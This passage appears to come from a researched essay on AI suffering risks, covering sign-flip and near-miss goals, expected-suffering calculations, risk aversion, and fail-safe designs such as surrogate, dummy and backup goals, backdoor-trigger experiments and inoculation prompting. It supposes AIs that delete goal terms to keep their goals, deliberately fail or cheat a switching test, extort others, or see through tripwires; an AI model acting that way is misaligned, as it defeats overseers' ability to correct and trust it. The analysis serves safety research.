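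It is also unclear what a realistic near miss would look like. In *Mediocre AI safety as existential risk*, one commenter calls near misses potentially an enormous concern, especially if people are short of time and try desperate alignment techniques. Another asks for a better example than Tomasik's two, because neither seems a likely result of doing 95% of the necessary research. A contributor to *How likely are s-risks (large-scale suffering outcomes)* suggests an AI that is curious about people, which might be as interested in their suffering as in their joy. Strictly speaking, this goal is indifferent because it gives welfare no weight, but someone could easily arrive at it while trying to give an AI something that humans value.

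### The one-in-a-million calculation

Premise 3 is about probability. By Tomasik's simple calculation, values that oppose suffering do more harm than good if a sign flip is more likely than one in a million. To see what that threshold depends on, let s be the share of all physically possible suffering that the future will contain by default, and let p be the probability of a sign flip. Without values that oppose suffering, the expected share is s. Suppose an AI with such values prevents all suffering if its sign is right and creates the maximum if its sign is wrong. The expected share is then

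**(1 − p) × 0 + p × 1 = p**

Giving the AI these values therefore increases expected suffering whenever p is greater than s. Tomasik gets his threshold by guessing that s is one millionth.

The result depends on the guess about how much suffering the default future contains. If it contains a thousandth of the possible suffering, because indifferent AIs use vast numbers of suffering workers, the probability of a flip has to be above one in a thousand. If it contains a billionth, a probability above one in a billion is enough. The calculation also assumes that an AI with the right sign prevents all of the default suffering. If it prevents only half, the threshold halves to about one in two million.

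Another assumption, that an AI that minimised human values would create as much suffering as possible, makes sign flips look too dangerous. People also care about beauty, knowledge and freedom, so the AI might put some of its resources into destroying those. If it created only a tenth of the possible suffering, the threshold would rise to about one in 100,000.

Estimates of how likely a flip is to go unnoticed range from less than one in a million to about one in 30,000, so they fall on both sides of Tomasik's threshold. DiGiovanni gives two general reasons to think any s-risk is unlikely: nobody has direct evidence of one, and most intelligent agents have reasons to shape the future towards something other than suffering. But better technology could increase the harm done by any agent that does have a reason to cause suffering.

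### How the ranking changes with the guesses

We can compare the three regions by multiplying each one's probability by the average share of possible suffering it would cause. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Kind of goal | Probability | Share of possible suffering | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0.5 | 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Near miss | 0.05 | 10⁻⁴ | **5 × 10⁻⁶** |
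| Sign-flipped | 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 10⁻⁷ |

On these figures, near misses contribute the most to expected suffering, ten times as much as indifferent goals and fifty times as much as sign flips. A sign flip would be by far the worst outcome, but it is so unlikely that it adds little to the total. "Worst" can therefore mean the region with the most terrible outcomes or the one that contributes most to expected suffering, and these may differ.

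It takes only one new guess to change the leader:

| Change to the figures | Indifferent | Near miss | Sign-flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | **5 × 10⁻⁶** | 10⁻⁷ |
| Sign flips have a probability of 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | **10⁻⁵** |
| Near misses cause no more suffering than indifferent goals | **5 × 10⁻⁷** | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Indifferent AIs use a hundred times more suffering workers | **5 × 10⁻⁵** | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ |

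None of these changes is far-fetched. A probability of one in 100,000 for a sign flip is within the range of people's estimates. The share for near misses depends on how many minds such an AI would create and whether their lives would be bad, and nobody has a good way to estimate either.

The table also leaves out aligned AIs, which account for most of the remaining 45% of the probability. If they caused an average of 10⁻⁵ of the possible suffering, perhaps by spreading wildlife, their expected share would be 4.5 × 10⁻⁶, almost as much as that of the near misses. The contributor who described the curious AI worries particularly about an AI that is aligned with a sadistic owner rather than with humanity, and does exactly what that owner wants.

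### Acting on very small probabilities

Suppose a catastrophic sign flip has a probability of one in a million. Some people would say that nobody should base decisions on such a small probability. The usual comparison is with "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger claims to be God and threatens to torture an unimaginable number of people unless you hand over $5. You can't be certain that the stranger is lying, and the threatened harm is so large that paying seems justified even after you multiply the harm by any reasonable probability that the threat is real.

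The participant in the GPT-2 discussion who gave the lowest estimate for sign flips would also give the mugger's claim a probability of about one in a million, and still wouldn't pay. People can rarely make a million statements of the same kind and be wrong only once, so an estimate of one in a million may mean only that someone hesitates to go lower. The participant thinks such an estimate is no reason to act.

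Sign flips differ from the mugging in two ways. A mugger chooses a threat to exploit you, and paying would encourage more threats, but a bug has no motive. There is also concrete evidence for sign errors, since one has already happened at a major AI company. People routinely act on risks this small when the evidence is good and the precaution is easy. For example, they fasten their seat belts for short drives with less than a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash. Checking code for a reversed sign is also easy, but giving up on alignment because of the same probability would mean losing whatever good an aligned AI could do.

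A more systematic answer is to limit how much value or disvalue a future can have. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an article from the research group Forethought, explains that if value has an upper limit, no prize justifies a fixed sacrifice once the probability of winning it is small enough. The article describes a class of theories that add up everyone's wellbeing and then apply a function such as tanh to the total. Tanh is nearly a straight line around zero but never goes above 1 or below −1.

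This function can greatly change the result of Tomasik's calculation, depending on where the scale starts to level off. Suppose the default future has a total wellbeing of −1 and a sign-flipped future has −1,000,000. After applying tanh, they score −0.76 and −1. The flipped future is only slightly worse than the default, so the values that oppose suffering do more harm than good only if the probability of a flip is above 76%. But if we choose larger units, so that the totals are −0.000001 and −1, the threshold is about 1.3 in a million, close to Tomasik's figure.

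A limit on badness is also hard to accept, because it implies that once a future contains enough torment, doubling the number of victims makes almost no difference. DiGiovanni notes that people commonly see each additional miserable life as just as bad as the one before, however many there are already, but see additional happy lives as adding less and less. On that view, value has something like an upper limit but no lower limit, which makes near misses matter more compared with success.

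### How the answer depends on ethics

Premise 4 compares the extra suffering with the benefits of alignment, so it depends on how far happiness can make up for suffering. Suppose that if nobody tries to give an AI human values, the result is certain to be an indifferent AI, with no happiness and 1 unit of suffering. Trying has a 50% chance of producing an aligned AI that creates 1,000 units of happiness and no suffering, a 45% chance of an indifferent AI, and a 5% chance of a near miss that creates 100 units of suffering. Trying then produces an expected 500 units of happiness and 5.45 units of suffering.

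| Ethical view | Score if nobody tries | Score if people try |
|---|---|---|
| Classical utilitarianism (happiness minus suffering) | −1 | **+494.55** |
| Negative utilitarianism (only suffering counts) | **−1** | −5.45 |
| "Positive utilitarianism" (only happiness counts) | 0 | **+500** |

With these invented figures, only the negative utilitarian accepts premise 4. Many views lie between classical and negative utilitarianism, counting a unit of suffering as k times as important as a unit of happiness. On these views, trying is worthwhile if k is less than about 112. Adding a one-in-100,000 chance of a sign flip that created a million units of suffering would lower that limit to about 35.

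The negative utilitarian's verdict can change too. Even someone who cares only about suffering can favour alignment if near misses are rare enough. If the chance of a near miss were 0.5% instead of 5%, with the difference going to indifferent AIs, expected suffering would be 0.995 units. That is slightly less than the 1 unit expected if nobody tries to align AI, because an aligned AI would also prevent the suffering that an indifferent AI's workers would have experienced.

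Tomasik points out that the safest of these views to give an AI as its goal depends on the kind of error. Positive utilitarianism is safest if the goal's sign flips, and negative utilitarianism is safest if the AI misunderstands happiness.

On other views, survival matters even though creating happy people isn't valuable. DiGiovanni describes "the Asymmetry", on which creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is at best neutral. Someone who holds this view could still care a great deal about the happiness of people who already exist. An aligned AI would save billions of them from the paperclip maker, so alignment would do a lot of good even if the future population had no positive value.

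People who are unsure which moral view is right might look for actions that most views support. Nearly every view holds that severe suffering is bad, which favours reducing near misses specifically. Another option is to ensure that humanity survives, so that later generations can work out the right view and act on it. DiGiovanni reports the counterargument that futures with vast suffering also tend to be ones where typical human values no longer determine what happens. In those futures, nobody could act on a better view.

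### Risk aversion and Pettigrew's argument

So far, the comparison has used expected values, which weight each outcome by its probability. Pettigrew (2022) questions this method in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* His target is longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are those that improve the far future. He doesn't discuss near-miss AIs, but his argument also concerns whether a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a larger chance of a wonderful one.

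Pettigrew illustrates reasonable caution with a birdwatcher called Sheila, who enjoys every new species equally. At one nature reserve, she is sure to see 49 new species. At another, she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second reserve has a higher expected number, 50, but he thinks she can rationally choose the first. An obvious reply is that if she prefers 49 for certain, perhaps seeing 100 species isn't worth twice as much to her as seeing 50.

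To allow for such caution, Pettigrew uses the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility. The theory ranks outcomes from worst to best and replaces the probability p of doing at least as well as each one with a weight, R(p). A moderately cautious person might have R(p) = p^1.5. For an even chance of 100 birds or none, the weight on seeing 100 is 0.5^1.5, or about 0.35, so Sheila would value the gamble at about 35 birds and choose the reserve with 49.

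Pettigrew then considers four possible futures, with utility measured in years of extremely happy human life. The probabilities are his, and the last column shows the result of applying R to them.

| Future | Utility | Probability | Weight for a cautious person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | About 99% | 98.5% |
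| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

The happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one, but the cautious person gives the miserable future almost five times as much weight. Suppose a charity can reduce the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, which makes all the other futures slightly more likely. By ordinary expected value, this reduction is worth about a billion years of extremely happy life. The cautious person would conclude that the reduction does harm, and that a charity working towards a painless end to humanity would do better.

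Pettigrew finds that this ranking depends on how good the happy future is, but not on the probability of extinction. If art, science and other achievements made that future more than about 2.5 times as valuable, a person with this degree of caution would prefer survival again.

The same method applies to alignment. Suppose success is worth +1, a near miss −1 and an indifferent AI 0. Someone who maximises expected value should aim at human values whenever success is more likely than a near miss. The table shows how much less near-miss risk the cautious person will accept.

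| Chance of success | Highest acceptable chance of a near miss, by expected value | Highest acceptable chance for a cautious person |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 10% | 10% | 2.1% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.07% |

Risk aversion therefore strengthens premise 4 most when alignment is unlikely to succeed. When success is fairly likely, the chance of a near miss must be substantial to change the decision.

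Pettigrew goes further and argues that even people who don't mind risk should be cautious on behalf of others. He imagines eight climbers roped together on a mountain. Five would risk serious injury to reach the summit, and three would rather turn back. The leader can't consult them, but she knows what each would prefer. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, because a decision that could seriously harm people should give extra weight to the cautious among them. Most people are averse to risk, so he thinks the same may apply to decisions about humanity's future.

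Critics doubt the comparison works. The climbers exist whatever the leader decides, but our choices affect who will exist in the future. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* argues that no known principle for combining people's attitudes to risk both respects those attitudes and works when the population can vary. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, a reply in the philosophy journal *The Monist*, adds that our actions can also change how future people feel about risk. It also objects that even a very cautious person might do better to reduce the dangers humanity will face than to hasten extinction. For AI, this would mean making near misses less likely without giving up on a good future.

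Pettigrew doesn't know what to conclude. He hopes his paper won't change where anyone donates, and many readers will take its conclusion as a sign that one of the assumptions is wrong.

### Why alignment work needn't do harm

Alignment work doesn't necessarily make the future worse, even if near misses are the worst region of goal space, because it can turn near misses into aligned AIs as well as indifferent AIs into near misses. In the earlier figures, an aligned AI causes no suffering, an indifferent one causes 1 unit and a near miss causes 100. Moving one percentage point of probability from indifference to a near miss therefore adds 0.99 units of expected suffering, while moving one point from a near miss to alignment removes 1 unit. For a negative utilitarian, research does harm only if it creates more near misses than it fixes. For a classical utilitarian, it would have to create about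 11 times as many, because each near miss it fixes also adds 1,000 units of happiness.

The worse near misses are, the more valuable it is to fix them. In this example, raising the suffering of a near miss from 100 units to a million would make it far more important to know which way research moves the probabilities, but it wouldn't help us find out.

Many safety researchers also aren't trying to give an AI the whole of human values. In the forum discussion, steve2152, who disclosed a conflict of interest, described the field's aim as preventing catastrophic accidents. Researchers might even conclude that giving an AI the whole of human values is too dangerous. St Jules replied that the two kinds of work are hard to separate, because research on how AIs learn values could later help someone make a risky attempt to instill them.

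They also disagreed about what to do when the effects of research are uncertain. St Jules thought reasonable people could assess most of the trade-offs differently, and that it might be impossible to say whether a given project helps on balance. In reply, steve2152 imagined two equally skilled teams about to play a complicated new board game. One spends an hour studying the rules, and the other throws them away and watches television. The first team might talk itself into a bad strategy, but he would still bet on that team. He thought a project with a clear benefit should go ahead unless someone could describe an equally clear danger.

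This is a good argument for studying near misses specifically. It is weaker for research that makes AIs follow human values more closely in general, because that work could itself cause a near miss. DiGiovanni concludes that alignment work is unlikely to be "robustly positive" for reducing s-risks. It could prevent an uncontrolled AI from running workers that suffer or starting destructive conflicts. But it could also increase the risk of near misses, give cruel people control of a powerful AI, or produce an AI that spreads sentient life without preventing its suffering.

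Stopping alignment research might not prevent these dangers. Companies want AIs that do what people ask, so they would probably keep training them with human feedback, perhaps with less understanding of how it can fail. Tomasik thinks that people worried about near misses can probably achieve more by studying how to avoid them than by changing the total amount of alignment research. *AI alignment researchers may have a comparative advantage in reducing s-risks* argues that the people who first worked on s-risks did so mainly because of their moral views, and had no particular advantage in finding practical ways to prevent them.

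## Designs meant to keep an AI away from goals worse than extinction

Developers can try to design out a sign flip or a near miss without knowing how likely either is. Yudkowsky suggests, as a general rule, that an AI's design should be a long way from any design that would lead to a fate worse than death, so that no small change could turn one into the other. An AI that contains a complete statement of human values, V, breaks this rule even if it works perfectly, because changing one sign turns V into −V.

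A bug could bring about the outcome with the lowest value of V, and so could a blackmailer who threatens the AI with it. The design therefore has to cope with both errors and threats.

### Why this danger might be avoidable

Yudkowsky doesn't ask for an AI design to be as far from extinction as from fates worse than death, since he thinks any AI powerful enough to help is bound to be close to one that would kill everyone. A fate worse than death requires a more specific kind of AI, one that wants, or at least singles out, certain terrible outcomes, so a design can stay much further away from it.

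The extra distance protects against mistakes that nobody has foreseen. Suppose one project in 100 makes a serious error, and one in 1,000 of the resulting designs leads to an outcome worse than extinction. That is one project in 100,000. Better checking might halve the errors, and so halve this risk. But if no error could turn the design into one that leads to such an outcome, the risk would be zero however many errors people made.

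The comparison with a reef fits sign flips better than near misses, because human values have only one complete reversal, while an AI could get happiness wrong in countless ways. Nobody has worked out which of those ways would make people miserable.

### A dummy goal

One fix that Yudkowsky considers is to add a dummy term, W, to the AI's utility function (this W has nothing to do with the W that stood for human welfare earlier):

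**U = V + W**

W gives an enormous penalty to any piece of paper with a certain meaningless string written on it. If a cosmic ray reversed the sign of U, the AI would fill the universe with these pieces of paper, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. A blackmailer would threaten to write the string instead of threatening to hurt people.

This works only if the penalty is larger than anything in V. Suppose torment lowers V by 100 for each unit of resources an AI spends on it. A reversed AI makes papers if they lower W by 200 per unit, but chooses torment if they lower it by only 50.

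Yudkowsky thinks the AI would delete W. Only a fault in an AI that has W, or a threat against such an AI, would ever cause these papers to be made. The AI could prevent them by building a successor without W, but this would leave V unprotected. In his terms, the goal isn't "reflectively consistent", because an AI with this goal would choose not to keep it.

His fix is to base W on an event that people don't care about but that would happen at least once anyway in the history of the universe. Deleting W wouldn't prevent this event, so the AI has some reason to keep W. Developers would also have to choose the weight on W so that the AI spends little effort on the event and doesn't neglect V.

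Even the patch may fail in an AI that controls a great deal. With the penalties above, the AI scores a universe full of the unwanted events as twice as bad as a universe of torment. Suppose the chance of a sign flip is one in a million, and a reversed AI could cause the event 10³⁰ times. If the AI keeps W, it should expect 10²⁴ events on average. It would still delete W, because it should then expect only the few events that happen naturally, along with a small risk of torment, which it penalizes less.

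The dummy also fails if an error reverses the sign of V alone, leaving U = −V + W, because the AI would then avoid the papers and torment people.

In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann doubts that the deletion problem is insurmountable. For example, an AI could value keeping its current goals as an end in itself. He admits that it isn't clear how to build this in, and that making changes to its goals impossible might be a mistake if there are good reasons for them that nobody has discovered yet.

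He also likes Stuart Armstrong's solution, which is to choose two excellent futures and score one of them 1, the other −1 and everything else 0. An AI that maximises the score aims for one excellent future, and a reversed AI aims for the other. The drawback is that torment and a merely good future both score 0. The AI would therefore prefer a 1% chance of the future that scores 1 and a 99% chance of torment to the certainty of a merely good future, because the gamble's expected score is 0.01. Armstrong's solution therefore depends on assumptions about which gambles are open to the AI.

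### An AI with a limited job

Yudkowsky thinks it is better to leave the dangerous information out of the AI. For an early AGI, he suggests a "Task AGI", which carries out specific jobs and avoids any other effects its operators haven't approved. An AI that designs vaccines has to know a lot of biology, but its goal doesn't have to include a ranking of fates worse than death. If a bug reversed the goal, the AI might try to cause as many side effects as possible, which could easily kill everyone, but it would have no particular reason to torment them.

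A limited AI also offers some protection against near misses. If it never tries to make people happy, it won't fill galaxies with minds it wrongly believes are happy. A blackmailer would gain nothing by threatening it with the torture of strangers, but could still threaten its operators.

The drawback is that such an AI won't create a good future on its own. Yudkowsky accepts this and concludes that developers of early AGI shouldn't aim for an AI that learns human values in general.

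### One label for death and everything worse

For AIs that learn from examples labelled by people, Yudkowsky suggests giving death and everything worse than death the same "bad" label. The table applies this to the four futures from the beginning, using the earlier formula U = G + w·Ŵ. Every future no better than extinction now has a Ŵ of zero.

| Future | G | True welfare | Ŵ with one label | U with the right sign (w = 1) | U with the sign of w reversed (w = −1) |
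|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factories, no people | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | **10** |
| People flourish | 4 | 100 | 100 | **104** | −96 |
| False happiness | 4 | −40 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Torment | 4 | −100 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

When Ŵ was accurate, an AI with the sign of its goal reversed chose torment. With this design, the reversed AI builds factories and everyone dies, while an AI with the correct sign still lets people flourish.

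Yudkowsky warns that an AI might end up with the full ranking anyway, and OpenAI's GPT-2 experiment suggests how. The labelers only picked the best of four continuations, so the other three got the same label. Over many such choices, the reward model could still learn that explicit text lost more often than dull text, and the reversed model wrote explicit text. A single label for everything worse than death would give the reward model less information, because a fate worse than death would never beat another bad outcome. But a reward model that learns to subtract points for mild pain might keep subtracting them as the pain worsens into agony, even if no label had marked agony as worse than death.

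This partly answers the reader who couldn't see how an AI would learn what people value without learning what they disvalue. The AI can still learn that health is better than pain, but nobody teaches it which of two terrible fates is worse. It may well work that out from its general knowledge, so the protection depends on the AI having a goal that doesn't use everything it knows.

Another reader objected that such an AI can't choose the lesser evil, because it would be indifferent between extinction and something worse. In the table, if flourishing weren't possible and torment let the AI build 11 units of factories instead of 4, it would choose torment even with the right sign. The reader gave the example of a severely ill person begging to die, whom the AI would refuse to help.

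How serious this is depends on how often the AI faces such choices, as the reader acknowledged. Operators could make those choices for an AI that does one job at a time. An AI in a fast-moving conflict with other AIs might have to choose by itself.

### Surrogate goals

The dummy term was partly a defence against blackmail, an idea Baumann develops. Suppose Alice cares about money and, even more, about staying alive. Bob could demand money by threatening to kill her. So she gives herself the surrogate goal of preventing any platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across from existing. If she cares about this enough, Bob can threaten to make such a sphere instead. She might still pay him, but if she refuses, at worst he makes the sphere.

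In the earlier calculation of when threats are worth making, the victim gave in one time in five and the threatening AI gained 1.2 units on average. These figures stay the same if the surrogate threat is just as effective and takes the same resources to carry out. But when the victim refuses, which happens four times in five, the result is now platinum spheres instead of suffering.

For this to work, several things have to go right:

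- The surrogate must rarely matter when nobody is making threats, or Alice will waste effort on it. She could also care about spheres only when someone makes them to carry out a threat, but this requires a reliable way to tell threats from ordinary trade.
- It must be separate from her real goals. If her surrogate were preventing murder, a death threat would target both at once.
- Bob must believe that she has it. Humans would struggle to prove this, but an AI might be able to let others inspect or simulate it.
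- Threats should become neither more nor less profitable. If they become less profitable, Bob may punish Alice for adopting the surrogate, and he would do so by attacking what she really cares about. If they become more profitable, she will face more of them.

The last condition is hard to maintain, since a new mining technique could make platinum spheres much easier to produce. Baumann adds in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that one side or the other will usually lack perfect information about how attractive the different threats are. Surrogate goals can also fail in groups. If Alice's whole family wants her to live and each member has a different surrogate goal, a death threat puts pressure on all of them, while a threat to make a sphere puts pressure on only one, so Bob might go back to death threats.

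In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tried to give language models a surrogate goal of preventing people from burning money. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a man's restaurant unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens instead to burn as much of its own money as the rumours would cost the restaurant. The researchers wanted the model to give in to both threats equally often.

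Explaining the surrogate goal in the prompt worked badly. Fine-tuning worked best, closely followed by a procedure with three separate prompts. The model first decided whether the scenario contained a threat to burn money, then rewrote any such threat as an ordinary one, and then responded to the rewritten version without seeing the original. This separation matters because a model that knows the threat is harmless may be less inclined to give in. A fourth method, which fine-tuned a model to do the rewriting, had similar results.

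The researchers also tested 1,216 situations in which money might burn but nobody was using that as a threat. The three-prompt procedure changed the models' behaviour by at most about 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning matched the responses to threats slightly better, but it had more effect in these situations, where it should have had none.

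The results are encouraging for a first experiment, but the models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus) are now old. Before the researchers added special instructions, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The experiment also tested only the victim's side, so no blackmailer had to believe in the surrogate goal or choose to target it. And the models could only give in or refuse, whereas a real restaurant owner could also answer rumours with favourable advertising. It isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

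Oesterheld and colleagues point out that if the AI cares equally about both threats, a blackmailer has no reason to prefer the harmless one. The AI could commit to giving in slightly less often to threats of real harm, but this would change its behaviour towards blackmailers who have never heard of surrogate goals.

### Backup goals

A surrogate goal gives others something harmless to threaten. A backup goal takes over if the AI's main goal turns out to be faulty. Gloor suggests making the backup goal simpler and less ambitious than the main goal, so that less can go wrong. His general argument for such "fail-safe" measures, which resembles Yudkowsky's, is that avoiding a limited set of terrible outcomes should be easier than achieving one excellent outcome. He thinks these measures are easiest to introduce where near misses are the danger, because researchers who are trying to get an AI's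 values right already worry about mistakes.

*Focus areas of worst-case AI safety* describes a similar proposal by Caspar Oesterheld. The backup goal could, for example, make the AI averse to risk and so more willing to compromise than to fight. Developers could also write both goals into a single utility function, with a condition that determines which one applies. The AI might then have no reason to resist the switch, because its utility function would already include it.

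How the AI might try to manipulate the test depends on the scores it expects under each goal. If it expects 50 points under its main goal and 80 under the backup, it has a reason to fail the test on purpose. If the scores are reversed, it has a reason to cheat to pass.

The test is a harder problem, as Gloor recognises. In Tomasik's MisconfiguredMinds scenario, a test that relied on the AI's own mistaken idea of happiness would not detect the misery. Developers would need a separate way to detect it, and if they had a reliable one, they could have used it to improve the main goal.

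A modest goal isn't necessarily safe either. Gloor compares the paperclip maker with a "paperclip protector", an AI whose only goal is to keep one paperclip safe. Simulating minds uses resources that the maker could turn into paperclips, but the protector has almost no other use for them. It could therefore devote whole galaxies to studying possible dangers to its paperclip, and some of those simulations might suffer. A good backup goal should limit what the AI does as well as what it aims for.

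Gloor also suggests giving early AIs harmless dummy goals during testing, in case one becomes powerful unexpectedly. Such a goal should be easy to program but complicated enough to test the AI's abilities. *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety* adds that a test environment could avoid giving the AI any reason to model other minds, since extortion and suffering simulations both depend on such modelling. It also proposes tripwires, which offer an AI a fake opportunity to gain power through extortion and shut it down if it accepts, though a superintelligent AI would probably recognise the trap.

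### What carries over to language models

Most of these designs assume that developers can decide what an AI's goal refers to. A language model learns about human values and their opposites from the same text, so developers can't easily keep it from learning about the worst outcomes. Doing so might not help, since Tice and colleagues suggest that a clear idea of bad behaviour can make a model easier to train out of it. By Yudkowsky's standard, today's models are poorly separated from hostile ones, because a little fine-tuning or one added vector can be enough to make a model act like a villain.

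Developers can still try to influence how a model fails. *Plan B* (Stastny, 2025), a talk about work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes something like a backup goal for language models. The researchers trained three models to give useful answers to harmful requests whenever a hidden trigger appeared. They then trained the models further without the trigger, teaching them to prefer refusing such requests to giving a useless answer, and a useless answer to a useful one.

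Ordinary safety training had barely changed how the models responded to the trigger. The new training greatly reduced the most harmful answers. It also made the models slightly more likely to comply with harmful requests, though usually with useless answers.

It is unclear how much the backup preference contributed to this. Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher, suggested a comparison in which models learned to refuse in German instead of giving useless answers. Stastny says his team realised at once that this would also be quite effective, but "for a stupid reason". Training a model on text that it would rarely write can change much of its behaviour, so the method may work partly by disrupting the hidden behaviour.

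### Inoculation prompting

Another approach tries to stop a model from developing a bad general character. Daniel Tan and colleagues proposed inoculation prompting in 2025, and the Center on Long-Term Risk lists the work among its research. Developers often have training data that teaches a useful skill along with a bad trait. In inoculation prompting, they add an instruction requesting the bad trait to each training example, then leave the instruction out when people use the model.

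In a simple test, every answer in the training data was in Spanish and in capital letters. During training, the researchers added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." When they removed the instruction, the model answered in English but still used capitals, so it had learned only the capitals as a general habit.

Tan and colleagues think this works because the instruction makes the bad trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour everywhere. The same idea explains why insecure code did little harm when users had asked for it for a class. Tan and colleagues also found that inoculation reduces emergent misalignment, protects against hidden triggers planted in the training data, and limits "subliminal learning", in which a model picks up another model's traits from seemingly unrelated data.

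The Center on Long-Term Risk warns in its persona agenda that the opposite instruction, telling a model to be strictly aligned, might make it more misaligned if training then rewards the mistakes it inevitably makes. The model would learn that an aligned AI behaves in those mistaken ways.

In research from 2026, Maxime Riché and Niels Warncke studied seven setups and found that inoculation is less selective than it first appeared. A model may learn to show everything from its training, including the useful skill, mainly when the instruction is present. The bad trait then seems to be gone partly because the test looks so different from the training. When Riché and Warncke varied the wording of the instruction, more of the useful skill carried over to ordinary use, but so did more of the bad trait. They warn that researchers can misread results on emergent misalignment in the same way.

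Prompts that resemble the inoculation instruction can also still bring out the bad trait, so the method makes hostile behaviour less likely in ordinary use without moving the model far from it. Kajetan Dymkiewicz and colleagues reduced this problem by using the instruction with only some of the training examples. They gave the examples they were confident were safe a variety of ordinary prompts instead. The bad trait then appeared no more often than in a model trained on clean data. Safe examples had to make up only 5% of the data, as long as the researchers repeated them until they filled a quarter of the training.

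A prompt can't inoculate against a trait that it can't bring out, so another method listed by the Center on Long-Term Risk replaces the prompt with an "inoculation adapter", a small add-on that has already learned the bad trait. Developers attach it to the model while the model learns the useful skill, then remove it. Across nine setups and five families of models, these adapters offered better trade-offs between keeping useful traits and suppressing bad ones, though the size of the improvement is uncertain. They also left fewer unexpected back doors than prompts did. But the versions that kept more of the useful trait generally suppressed the bad one less and left more back doors.
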